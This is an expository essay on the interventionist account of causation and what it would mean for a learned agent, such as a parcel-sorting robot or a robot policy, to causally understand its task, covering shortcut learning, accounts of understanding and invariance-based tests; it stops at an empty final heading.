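# What it would mean for a learned agent to have causal understanding of its task

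## What is a causal claim, and what is an intervention?

A learned agent is a computer system that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include robots steered by neural networks and the language models behind chatbots. People often ask whether such an agent understands what causes what in its task, or has only picked up patterns that happened to hold in its training data. This question is hard to settle without a clear definition of "cause". The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed interventionism, an account of causation that gives the word a fairly exact meaning. On this account, to claim that one thing causes another is to claim that the second would change if something outside the system changed the first in the right way.

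The basic idea is older. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* recounts, philosophers were already linking causes to human action in the 1940s, and writers on experimental design have long assumed that varying a cause is a way to vary its effect. Most of the difficulty is in saying what "in the right way" means.

### Seeing and doing

A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings on a storm. A falling needle is therefore a good reason to expect bad weather, unless someone pushed it down by hand. Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that the reading does not explain the storm, however well it predicts one, because moving the needle neither produces storms nor prevents them.

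A causal model lets one calculate the difference. It is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3, provided the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level, provided someone presses the igniter. Meat on the grill cooks to a degree that matches the flame, from raw at 0 to well done at 3. If the knob is at 3, the gas is connected and someone presses the igniter, the meat comes out well done.

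To work out the effect of an intervention on a variable, we replace that variable's rule with the chosen value and leave every other rule alone. If we set the flame to 1 by some outside means, the meat comes out rare, while the knob and the gas level stay at 3. The intervention changes the flame's effects but not its causes, just as moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the air pressure. The model has no variable for oxygen, although the flame couldn't burn without it. Oxygen is a background condition, a factor that a generalisation leaves out but on which its truth may depend.

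Pearl writes an intervention with the do-operator. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y given that someone has observed X to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y given that an intervention has set X to x. The same encyclopedia entry has an example in which the two differ widely. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on her migraines. A friend who only watches will see a migraine on about 65% of the days when Cheryl eats a banana and about 12% of the days when she does not. If the friend instead decides by coin toss whether she eats one, the migraine rate is 26% either way, because whether she eats a banana no longer depends on whether she has the deficiency.

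Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three levels. At the level of association, we ask what we can infer about Y from seeing X. At the level of intervention, we ask what Y will be if someone does X. At the top level, the counterfactual, we ask what would have happened in a particular case if X had been different, given what did happen. Information from a lower level does not in general settle questions at a higher one. The friend's 65% and 12% are facts about association, and on their own they are as consistent with a world in which bananas cause migraines as with Cheryl's world.

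A second case from the entry illustrates the less obvious step from intervention to counterfactual. Suppose that 11% of people exposed to asbestos get lung cancer and 6% of unexposed people do, and that a perfect experiment would give the same two rates. Ted was exposed and has cancer. Would he have escaped it without the exposure? In one population that fits the rates, 6% of people get cancer whether or not they are exposed, and another 5% get it only if exposed. Ted's chance of having escaped is then 5 in 11, or about 45%. In another population that fits equally well, 11% get cancer only if exposed and a different 6% get it only if not exposed, so Ted would certainly have escaped. No experiment on the group as a whole can distinguish these two populations.

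A what-if question is about how an outcome would have differed if some variable had been set differently. With a complete causal model, one can answer it in three steps. One first uses what actually happened to update one's beliefs about the unmeasured factors, then replaces the rule for that variable, and then recomputes the outcome.

### What counts as an intervention

Free actions can mislead us about causes, so being freely chosen is not enough to make an action an intervention. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B when bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. But an experimenter might watch the air pressure and freely choose to set the barometer dial to match it. Storms would still follow low readings, even though the dial does not cause them.

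Woodward and Hitchcock therefore define an intervention by its causal position and leave freedom out of it. Call the intervention I, the variable it changes X, and the outcome of interest Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions, which in plain words are these:

- **M1.** I alone settles the value of X. Whatever normally controls X loses its hold, as air pressure loses its hold on a needle that someone has clamped.
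- **M2.** I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- **M3.** Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is a cause of I. The experimenter who consults the air pressure before setting the dial breaks this condition.
- **M4.** I leaves all other causes of Y at the values they had, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

The placebo effect is the standard example of a violation of M2. A doctor gives patients a drug that does nothing, but being given it raises their hopes, which speeds recovery. Patients who take the drug do better than patients who do not, even though the doctor chose freely who would get it, because the doctor's act affects recovery through hope and not through the drug. Drug trials prevent this by giving the comparison group a dummy pill, so that both groups have the same hopes.

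M4 overlaps with M2, but Woodward's 1997 wording shows that M4 also requires the intervention to be uncorrelated with other causes of Y for any reason, including coincidence. If the patients who got the drug happened to be younger than those who didn't, the comparison is spoiled even though nobody made a mistake.

The four conditions don't require a person to carry out the intervention, so a lightning strike or a burst pipe can count as one if it has the right causal history. Scientists who look for "natural experiments" are seeking such events. A causal claim can also be true when nobody is able to carry out the intervention. Perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull on the sea without also disturbing the tides in some other way. Woodward holds that Newtonian theory still determines what would happen to the tides if only the pull changed, and that this is enough for the claim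 that the moon causes them.

With the conditions in hand it is possible to see exactly what a causal claim adds to a statistical one. The encyclopedia entry sets out two systems of equations for three measured quantities X, Y and Z, with U and V standing for unmeasured influences. In the first system,

Y = aX + U
Z = bX + cY + V

so that X and Y are both direct causes of Z. Now substitute the first equation into the second. The result is

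Y = aX + U
Z = dX + W

where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. This is only algebra, so the two systems have the same solutions and agree on every correlation among X, Y and Z. Yet in the second system Y is not a cause of Z at all. Take a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, which makes d = 7. Hold X still and raise Y by one unit from outside. If the first system is the true causal model, Z goes up by 3. If the second is, Z stays put, and the correlation between Y and Z that remains once one allows for X comes from unmeasured influences that U and W share. No quantity of passive data on the three variables can decide between the two. One intervention on Y can.

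The account looks circular because it defines causes in terms of interventions, and all four conditions for an intervention use causal terms. Interventionists grant part of this, since they do not claim to reduce causation to anything else. But they reply that one can test whether X causes Y without already knowing the answer, because the test relies on knowing how I bears on X and on the *other* causes of Y. Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, answers that this only moves the problem back, because establishing that I causes X requires a second intervention, on I, which in turn requires a third, and so on without end. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2013), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, take the regress seriously as a puzzle about how anyone first acquires causal knowledge. They suggest that it starts with a simpler notion of cause, which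 children get from their own actions, and that the interventionist notion later extends and corrects it.

That answer seems reasonable, though it matters little for judging trained machines, because the people who run the tests already have some causal knowledge. For example, an engineer who tosses a coin to choose the colour of a box already knows that the coin doesn't affect the box's weight. Baumgartner's own argument is compatible with practical methods of intervention, provided that they rest on some independent notion of cause.

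### A parcel-sorting robot

Suppose a robot sorts parcels onto two conveyor belts. Heavy parcels, those over 15 kg, jam the weak belt. The strong belt can carry any parcel but has little room, so putting a light parcel there is also a mistake. Weights are spread evenly from 5 to 25 kg, so half of the parcels are heavy. Half of the parcels come from supplier A, which uses brown boxes, and half from supplier B, which uses white ones. 95% of A's parcels are heavy, compared with 5% of B's. The robot has a camera that detects the colour of each box and a weight sensor that reports "heavy" or "light" but misclassifies 5% of parcels at random.

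Out of every 1,000 parcels, then, about 475 are heavy and brown, 25 light and brown, 25 heavy and white, and 475 light and white. Suppose training has left the robot with one of two simple rules. The colour rule sends brown parcels to the strong belt and white parcels to the weak one. It fails on the 25 light brown parcels and the 25 heavy white ones, so it scores 95%. The weight rule uses the sensor reading, fails whenever the sensor does, and also scores 95%. The two rules disagree on about 95 parcels in the thousand, and each is right on about half of them. Their training scores give no reason to prefer one rule to the other, which is an instance of a general limit on what training data can reveal.

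Now suppose someone repaints each box brown or white on the toss of a coin. Colour no longer predicts weight. Half of the brown boxes are heavy and half of the white ones are light, so the colour rule is right 50% of the time. In Pearl's notation, P(heavy | brown) is 0.95 but P(heavy | do(brown)) is 0.5. If the suppliers instead swap colours, so that A ships in white and B in brown, only 5% of brown boxes are heavy and only 5% of white ones are light, so the colour rule is right 5% of the time. The weight rule stays at 95% throughout because paint doesn't affect the sensor.

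| | Colours as in training | Colours by coin toss | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Weight rule | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The coin toss meets all four conditions if the paint weighs almost nothing. Heavy paint would break M2, because painting would then change the weight directly. The swap, strictly, breaks M3. For any single parcel it changes only the colour, but across the whole stream the new colour still depends on the supplier, which also affects the weight. Colour is therefore as informative as before, but the relationship is reversed, which is why the score drops to 5% rather than 50%.

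The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps observations to actions; the colour rule and the weight rule are two possible policies. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use, and both ways of recolouring the boxes produce one. Here, a *shortcut* is a feature, such as box colour, that goes with the right action in training but isn't what makes the action right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the word for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, though the difference is only one of labelling.

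*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) sets the condition P(a | u, v) = P(a | u) for an ideal robot policy, where a is the action, u is the features that bear causally on the right action, and v is the remaining features. Such a policy is free of shortcuts because, once u is given, v makes no difference to the action. In a picking task, u might be the shape and position of an object and v the texture of the background. The weight rule meets this condition because a heavy parcel goes to the strong belt with probability 0.95 whatever its colour. The colour rule fails it because that probability is 1 if the heavy parcel is brown and 0 if it is white.

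Real robots do fail in this way. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0, a policy that takes camera images and written instructions, on two sets of demonstrations. One set paired the first camera position with one instruction, and the other paired the second position with a different instruction. When the researchers gave the second instruction from the first camera position, the robot carried out the first instruction, because the policy relied on the viewpoint instead of the words. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) uses such crossed pairings as its standard test, which closely resembles the colour swap.

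A robot with the weight rule responds to the cause of jams only indirectly, through its sensor. The sensor is like a barometer. Forcing its display to "light" would not make a 20 kg parcel any lighter. The reading is useful because it depends on the weight. If someone puts a 12 kg brick into an 8 kg white box, the reading will almost always change, but the colour will not.

It is also easy to confuse what causes the robot's action with what makes that action right. If the robot follows the colour rule, painting a heavy brown box white causes a jam, because it changes which belt the robot picks. If a separate intervention holds the choice of belt fixed, the paint makes no difference. So colour affects which belt this robot picks, but not which belt is right for the box. The weight rule avoids that fault, but it too has an invariance range, the set of interventions and background changes under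 which it keeps working. A worn motor that lowers the weak belt's limit to 12 kg is outside that range.

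## What does "understanding" add to success at a task?

The robot with the weight rule keeps sorting well after someone repaints the boxes. Two people could agree about everything it does and still disagree about whether it understands why the weak belt jams, because "understands" can mean at least four things:

- The robot's choices respond to what really causes jams.
- Its choices under many interventions carry the information in a causal model of jams, so that an observer could work the model out by watching.
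- The robot itself holds such a model and uses it to choose.
- The robot can state what jams depend on and explain why.

The weight rule does respond to the real cause, through its sensor. But the robot normally sends a 13 kg parcel to the weak belt even when a worn motor has reduced the belt's limit from 15 kg to 12 kg, so nobody could tell from its choices that jams depend on the motor.

Suppose a second robot has better instruments: a scale that reads to the nearest kilogram, and a gauge that shows how much the weak belt can currently carry, from 10 to 15 kg. Its policy is a table that assigns a belt to each of the 126 combinations of 21 possible weights and 6 possible limits. An observer who knows what the robot is for can vary the weights and limits and watch which belt it chooses. The lightest parcel it puts on the strong belt weighs 16 kg when the limit is 15 kg, and 13 kg when the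 limit is 12 kg. The observer can conclude that a parcel jams the weak belt when its weight exceeds the limit. (Some theorems derive a causal model from an agent's behaviour in much the same way.) But the robot has only its table, and no entry in it contains information about jams or affects any other entry.

A third robot reads the same instruments and calculates whether the weight exceeds the limit. If it does, the robot predicts a jam and chooses the strong belt. It makes the same choice as the table in all 126 cases, and the difference shows only when someone modifies their internals. If the gauge reads 2 kg too high, an engineer can correct the calculating robot by subtracting 2 in one place, but has to rewrite 12 entries to correct the table.

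Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes a similar distinction from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system conforms to a rule if its inputs and outputs fit the rule. It has tacit knowledge of the rule if the rule describes some structure inside the system that helps cause those outputs, even if finding that structure takes a lot of interpretation. It has explicit knowledge if it stores the rule, for example in a database, and looks it up. A network that tells cats from dogs might conform equally well to a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils, so its answers on ordinary pictures wouldn't show which rule it uses, if either.

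The calculating robot has a model but cannot state it. A robot can also state a correct explanation without having a model. If the colour-rule robot were fitted with a loudspeaker that played the sentence "heavy parcels jam the weak belt", it would play that sentence even while putting a heavy white parcel on the weak belt. A correct explanation therefore does not guarantee anything else on the list.

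### What philosophers require

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability. A person who understands something knows what depends on what, and can therefore answer what-if questions about it. Such questions are also central to Woodward's account of explanation. People can show this ability by controlling the thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it, and the more they can control, predict or explain, the deeper their understanding. Science requires explanation in particular, because other people must be able to check and use the result.

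By this standard the weight rule shows a little understanding, since it copes with changed contents but not with a worn motor. The table shows more. Ylikoski thinks an internal model probably helps cause understanding, but denies that understanding consists in having one, because we judge people by what they can do. The calculating robot still shows more understanding than the table, since it can also predict a jam when a person puts a parcel on the wrong belt. But if the table had a column of predicted outcomes, the two robots would show equal understanding. Some readers will see this as a reason to reject the account, though it seems less strange given how few tasks have only 126 cases.

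The model need not be inside the agent either. *External representations and scientific understanding* (Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, 2015) counts work with outside aids, such as scientific models, as part of a person's thinking. *Dissecting explanatory power* (Ylikoski and Kuorikoski, 2010) lists five ways one explanation can be better than another: it may be less sensitive to changes in background conditions, more precise, more accurate, better integrated with other knowledge, or easier to grasp. These qualities can conflict. For example, "parcels that are too heavy for the motor jam the belt" holds for any motor, while "parcels over 15 kg jam the belt" is more precise but holds only as long as the motor's limit is 15 kg.

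An older view is that understanding why something happened means knowing its cause. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm defends this view against an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A fire chief tells a young boy that faulty wiring burned his house down. The boy believes this and can repeat it, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows the cause without understanding why the house burned down. Grimm replies that there are two ways to know a cause. The boy might just accept the sentence, or he might also see that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. He has some understanding only in the second case, though less than the chief has.

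The loudspeaker only produces the sentence. The weight rule doesn't qualify as understanding either, because it connects a sensor reading to a belt and contains nothing about jams. The calculating robot is a much better candidate, even though it has no information about how a heavy load stalls a motor. Grimm likewise allows that people can understand something without knowing the underlying mechanism. Someone who knows that chopping onions makes their eyes water understands something about it. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible understands more, such as that another vegetable with those compounds would have the same effect. If understanding required the chemistry, it could also require the physics beneath it, and most everyday understanding would no longer count.

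According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Alison Hills thinks understanding requires "cognitive control", the ability to work with the relationship between a fact and its reason and draw a variety of conclusions from it. Merely believing that one thing is so because of another is not enough. In one of her examples, someone learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. Asked about fish, or about animals that live in better conditions, this person may have no answer. The calculating robot has a similar weakness. It can predict a jam from a weight and a limit, but suppose a 14 kg parcel jams the belt while the gauge shows 15. A mechanic would suspect the gauge, but the robot can't unless its designers also enabled it to reason from effects back to causes.

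Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, connects understanding more closely to action. On this view, to understand why something is so, one must represent a successful explanation and be able to use it to form rational intentions in a range of conditions. If the manager asked for a jam to test the jam alarm, the calculating robot's prediction would still be useful, provided that the robot could accept a new goal. The table would not help unless it were reinterpreted, because its entries only name the best belt for the old goal.

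According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that we understand an event by grasping how its description follows from other things we believe, in an argument whose steps mirror the causal process. For a jam, the argument might be that this parcel weighs 20 kg, the limit is 15 kg, and any load over the limit stalls the motor, so the belt will jam. One could also sensibly predict that the belt will probably jam because the box is brown and brown boxes are nearly always heavy, but the colour doesn't cause the jam. The calculating robot carries out a simple version of the causal argument. It's harder to say whether the robot *grasps* that the conclusion follows, and it's not obvious what further fact about the robot would settle it.

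Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa don't think that grasping is anything special. Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, one must be able to notice if it isn't. Khalifa thinks that the abilities involved in understanding are unremarkable. If they are right, there is less reason to look for an extra mental ingredient in a machine and more reason to ask which dependences it can track.

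### Accounts written for AI

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding and gives each a sign to look for inside the network. For conceptual understanding, the sign is a "feature", a direction in the space of the network's internal activity that corresponds to one thing however it is presented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. State-of-the-world understanding requires links between features that reflect facts, and sometimes a record that changes as the world does. For instance, a network trained on lists of Othello moves kept track of the pieces on the board. Principled understanding appears when a compact circuit replaces memorised cases, as it did in a small network that learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours.

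A parcel robot could have all three (a feature for weight, a running record of the belt's limit, and one comparison in place of 126 entries) and still have the causes wrong. The colour rule is also a compact circuit, and a robot could have an excellent feature for "brown". Freeborn (2026) likewise argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that shortcuts in general compress the training data, but by relying on accidents of that data.

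Freeborn's own model has four conditions. An agent understands a property of some system to the extent that:

1. part of the agent works as an adequate model of the system;
2. this model tracks the property without memorising cases;
3. stable connections, such as sensors and rules for reading the output, tie the model to the things it is about;
4. the agent can use the model to derive the property.

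Memorisation has a mathematical definition here. Let L(D) be the length of the shortest code that simply lists the data D, L(H) the length of a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the length of whatever one must add to recover the data once one has H. A hypothesis compresses the data only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A table that lists every case saves no space. If the parcel robot's scale read to the half-kilogram, its table would almost double in length, but the rule that compares weight with the limit would stay the same length.

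The fourth condition helps decide whose model it is. Suppose an engineer records the table robot's choices and builds a separate program that predicts jams from them. The program may be excellent, but the robot doesn't use it. Freeborn does count equipment outside the network as part of the agent if it is fixed before use, runs automatically and contributes to the agent's normal performance. This limit is useful because without it, almost any machine would have a causal model if a skilled enough person studied it.

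To test for memorisation, Freeborn suggests changing features that should make no difference and checking that the agent's predictions stay roughly the same. Repainting the boxes is such a test. The test is necessary, but a robot that puts every parcel on the strong belt would pass it. One also needs testing interventions, which change something that *should* make a difference, such as the weight.

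Freeborn describes causal understanding only briefly and leaves it for others to develop. For a property p, the agent's model would have to capture P(p | do(X = x)) and not only P(p | X = x). A model that predicted jams from the suppliers' usual colours would capture only the second, and its predictions would be good only until someone changed the colours by painting. This is the right kind of condition, but it doesn't specify which variables the agent must cover, how widely, or how many mistakes it may make.

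### Shortcuts in machines and in people

Sceptics have often compared language models to a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which seems intelligent only because it looks up every reply in a gigantic table. Beckmann and Queloz think the circuits found inside language models make this comparison untenable. They also raise a sceptical argument that is probably better. A language model contains many mechanisms of very uneven quality, working side by side with little central control. When the model gets something right, we can't tell from the answer whether it used a general principle or many shortcuts. Even where researchers have found a good circuit, other mechanisms can overwhelm it. One such circuit checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but models still reject valid arguments more often when the premises sound implausible.

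Suppose the calculating robot also has a colour shortcut left over from training, and that it uses this shortcut instead of its calculation whenever a parcel is within 3 kg of the 15 kg limit, which is about 30% of parcels. If colour is as good a guide near the limit as elsewhere, and we ignore rounding by the scale, the robot is right 98.5% of the time in ordinary conditions, 85% when a coin toss decides the colours, and 71.5% when the suppliers swap colours. An investigator who looked inside the robot would find a good model of jams, and the robot would be using it except for parcels close to the limit.

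One reply is that people would fail such a strict standard too. Ylikoski describes experiments in which Frank Keil and colleagues asked people to rate how well they knew how various devices work. The participants then wrote an explanation, answered questions that experts considered central, and read an expert's account, re-rating their original knowledge after each step. The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were shocked at how little they had known. Many of us are wrong about how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle. People judged their knowledge of facts and procedures much more accurately.

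The reply works well against anyone who says that a machine must be able to explain its task before we can credit it with any understanding, since people who are wrong about how pedals work can still ride bicycles. The reply is much weaker against the argument about mixed mechanisms, which concerns what an agent will do when conditions change. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on shortcuts, but say that people can notice and override them, and look for simpler principles that cover more cases. People do seem able to do this, though Keil's results suggest that they don't do it very reliably. A person who sorted close cases by colour would make the same mistakes as the robot, and we should describe their grasp of the task in the same way.

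### Causes of the choice and causes of the jam

Evidence about mechanisms can also mislead. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its usual maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz rightly take this to show that the feature influences what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the model can work out what would happen to the bridge if one of its main cables snapped.

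The same holds for the colour-rule robot. If an engineer forces its internal signal for "brown" to stay on, every parcel goes to the strong belt. The engineer now has a causal explanation of the robot's choices, but the robot knows no more about jams than it did before. Showing that the robot grasps a cause in the world requires showing that changing a parcel's weight changes some signal inside the robot, that the choice of belt depends on that signal, and that the new choice is right for the new weight. Interventions on a network's internals can establish the second of these, but the other two require changes to actual parcels.

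### The form of a definite claim

Instead of asking whether an agent understands its task, one can ask for a claim of this form:

> This agent tracks how Y depends on X, for these interventions, over this range of conditions, at this level of description, to this accuracy.

None of the philosophers above states the form in this way. It combines Woodward's focus on interventions and the range over which a dependence holds with Ylikoski's idea that one can always specify how much someone understands. For the weight rule, the completed claim would be that the robot tracks, at the level of "heavy" and "light" and with 95% accuracy, how the right belt for a parcel depends on its weight when someone changes the contents or colour of the boxes. The range would cover cases where the weak belt's limit stays at 15 kg and the sensor works as it did in training. For the calculating robot without the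 colour shortcut, the range would include limits from 10 to 15 kg, and the level would be whole kilograms.

To state the claim more exactly, let f(x, b) be the value that Y would take if an intervention set X to x under background conditions b, and let g(x, b) be the agent's answer, which may be a prediction or the value its action relies on. The claim is that g(x, b) = f(x, b) in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the stated cases, where ε is the acceptable error rate. The claim should specify whether ε is an average. The robot with the leftover shortcut averages 85% under the coin toss, but it is perfect on most parcels and performs at chance on those near the limit. The stated cases must also include some in which a change to X changes Y, because otherwise an agent that ignores X could be right every time.

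"Tracks" is deliberately modest, since it covers only what the agent does. Replacing it with "holds and uses a model of" or "can explain" makes a stronger claim, which needs a different kind of evidence. The form works for people as well. Freeborn mentions a physicist who catches a ball without working out any equations. The physicist tracks how the ball's path depends on the speed and angle of the throw, for ordinary throws on Earth, but would probably miss on the Moon. Using Newton's laws, the same physicist can also explain the path, and the range then includes the Moon.

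## Which interventions must the agent handle, and over what range?

Most true generalisations, even coincidental ones, still hold when something irrelevant changes. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, gives the example that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. That would still be true if Mars were somewhere else or China had a different leader. But the generalisation fails when someone changes one of the things it is about, for example by dropping a penny into the pocket, because the penny doesn't turn into a dime.

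Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, therefore require a generalisation to hold under at least some testing interventions before it can explain an outcome. A testing intervention changes the generalisation's own variables in a way that should change the outcome if the generalisation is right. A change in the price of tea in China doesn't qualify, because almost any generalisation would still hold after it. Adding 2 kg to an 18 kg parcel changes a relevant variable, but it isn't a testing intervention either, because the parcel still belongs on the strong belt. Adding 4 kg to a 13 kg parcel is one, because the correct belt changes from weak to strong.

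Tests of agents differ in the same way, because the right action stays the same in some and changes in others. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) calls a change "task-preserving" if it alters what the camera sees, for example through new lighting, but not the expert's action. A policy that acts as before under such a change has shown that it is insensitive to a distractor. When the right action does change, a policy that changes its action to match has shown that it follows the cause, or at least something that the test changed along with the cause.

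A policy that ignores its instructions can seem to understand them, because rewording them doesn't change what it does. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested a robot policy that did nearly as well when they reworded its instructions. On one set of tasks, it also did about as well with no instruction. When they named a different object, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup, its success fell almost to zero, because it tended to carry on with the original task. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that two newer policies were fairly insensitive to rephrasing, and even to the names of objects that weren't there, but reacted strongly to blank instructions and to changed directions.

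A policy can also follow the cause and be distracted by other things, so a full claim needs both kinds of test. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, combine them in one score. Let R be how much the policy's action changes when it should stay the same, and let S be the fraction of the required change that the policy makes when its action should change. The score is

F = 2S(1 − R) / (S + (1 − R)),

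which is high only if S is high and R is low.

To adapt this to parcels, suppose a tester first repaints each box brown or white on the toss of a coin, so that R is the fraction of parcels that switch belts. The tester then changes the contents of each box so that its weight crosses 15 kg, and S is the fraction that switch to the right belt. If we ignore sensor errors, four simple policies get these results:

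| Policy | Success in training | R | S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the strong belt | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong belt if brown | 95% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong belt if heavy or brown | 97.5% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Strong belt if heavy | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third policy is almost perfect in training, but it responds to weight only when the box is white. The fourth gets a perfect score, but that score covers only changes to the paint and contents, so we can't tell from it what would happen if someone changed the motor.

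### Wider ranges and better accuracy

Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who wrote in 1944 about a driver testing a car on a flat, dry road. The driver could learn very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the throttle position, and might need to know nothing else to drive at a chosen speed. But that relation would no longer hold on a hill, in a headwind, or after a mechanic had cleaned the spark plugs, while the engineering principles behind the engine still would. For Hitchcock and Woodward, one explanation is deeper than another if it uses a generalisation with a wider invariance range, and so can be used to answer more what-if questions.

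Their own running example is a plant whose height Y depends on water X₁ and fertiliser X₂:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where U stands for unknown influences. This explains a little about the plant's height, because a gardener could use it to predict the effect of extra water. A theory of how plants grow would explain more, because it would still hold in conditions where the simple equation fails. Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalisation can be more invariant than another, and each has a counterpart in agents.

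The simplest way to improve is to become more accurate over the same range. Galileo's law of free fall is h = at², where h is the height in metres, t is the time in seconds and a is about 4.9. A more precise measurement of local gravity improves the law's predictions for the same set of drops. Likewise, if a parcel robot's sensor misreads 2% of parcels instead of 5%, the robot gets better without handling anything new.

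A generalisation can also hold wherever its rival does and in other conditions too. Woodward compares the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, with the van der Waals equation, which for one mole of gas is

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT.

Here P is pressure, V volume, T temperature and R a constant, while a allows for the attraction between molecules and b for their size. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a percent if the gas fills 25 litres. If the gas is squeezed into half a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40 bar, which is much closer to the truth. Similarly, the robot that calculates whether a parcel's weight exceeds the belt's limit can work over a wider range than the robot with a table of 126 cases. Given a gauge that reads low enough, the calculating robot could handle a motor that carries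 only 8 kg, for which the table has no entry.

When two ranges overlap but neither contains the other, Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that it may be reasonable to prefer the generalisation whose range extends further on both sides of the actual values. Suppose that one robot is reliable for parcels from 5 to 16 kg and another for parcels from 12 to 25 kg. The second is the better choice for a depot where most parcels weigh about 15 kg, because the first would become unreliable if someone added 2 kg to a typical parcel.

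### Right only at isolated points

Hitchcock and Woodward also construct a strange version of Galileo's law:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at².

If an object falls from one of the listed heights, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the formula agrees with Galileo's. If the listed heights are 5, 10 and 20 metres, the formula is correct for a fall from 10 metres, and it is still correct after a testing intervention in which someone raises the starting point to 20 metres. But for a fall from 8 metres it gives about 4 seconds instead of 1.3, and for 12 metres it makes t² negative, so it gives no fall time.

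Hitchcock and Woodward compare this formula to a broken watch that is right twice a day and are inclined to say it explains nothing. They suggest a generalisation should hold under all testing interventions within some neighbourhood of the actual values.

A policy that has memorised its training cases resembles this formula. Suppose a depot ships twenty products, each with its own fixed weight, and a robot has learned the right belt for each of the twenty weights but chooses at random for any other. The robot makes no mistakes when a tester swaps one product for another, even though many of the swaps are testing interventions. But if the packers add 300 grams of padding to every box, its score falls to about 50%, provided that none of the new weights matches another product's. Fei and colleagues suspect something like this in several robot policies, which coped well with extra objects on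 the table but failed much more often when the target object was in a new place.

The neighbourhood condition can be too weak when there are only two possible outcomes. For a 10 kg parcel, no change of less than 5 kg affects which belt is correct, so a small neighbourhood contains no testing interventions. A robot that ignored weight could meet the condition there. The best tests therefore use parcels just above and just below the limit, such as 14 and 16 kg, and include weights between those used in training.

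### How someone changed the variable

Whether a generalisation holds can also depend on how the variable got its new value. A gardener with a high-pressure hose might give a plant the intended amount of water but damage it. Hitchcock and Woodward say that this isn't an intervention on the amount of water, because the hose also affects the plant's height through the damage it does. The case is harder if the gardener gives the plant a whole season's water on the last day. This arguably is an intervention on the total amount, but the plant won't grow as the equation predicts. Hitchcock and Woodward propose replacing the total with a separate variable for each week, which raises the question of how detailed a causal claim should be. They don't think it matters much which of these cases count as interventions, since both show a limit on where the equation holds.

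We should distinguish a dependence in the world from the agent's response to it. Suppose someone adds a 6 kg brick to a 12 kg parcel, either before or after the robot weighs it. The parcel would jam the weak belt in both cases, but the robot will choose the correct belt only if the brick was there when it weighed the parcel. So a claim about the robot should cover only weight changes that happen before weighing, even though jams depend on weight in the same way whenever the change happens.

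In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) tested ten robot policies by running simulated tasks three times: with no change, with a change already in place when the affected instruction began, and with the same change introduced while the robot was moving. Changes to what the robot saw, such as a shifted camera, reduced success by 5.4 percentage points less when introduced mid-motion than when in place from the start. Returning the robot to the start of the instruction removed this benefit, which suggests that it came from the progress the robot had already made. Timing had no detectable effect for physical changes, such as moving the target or pushing the arm. A claim that a policy can cope with a shifted camera is therefore incomplete unless it includes when the camera shifts.

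### Making a background condition explicit

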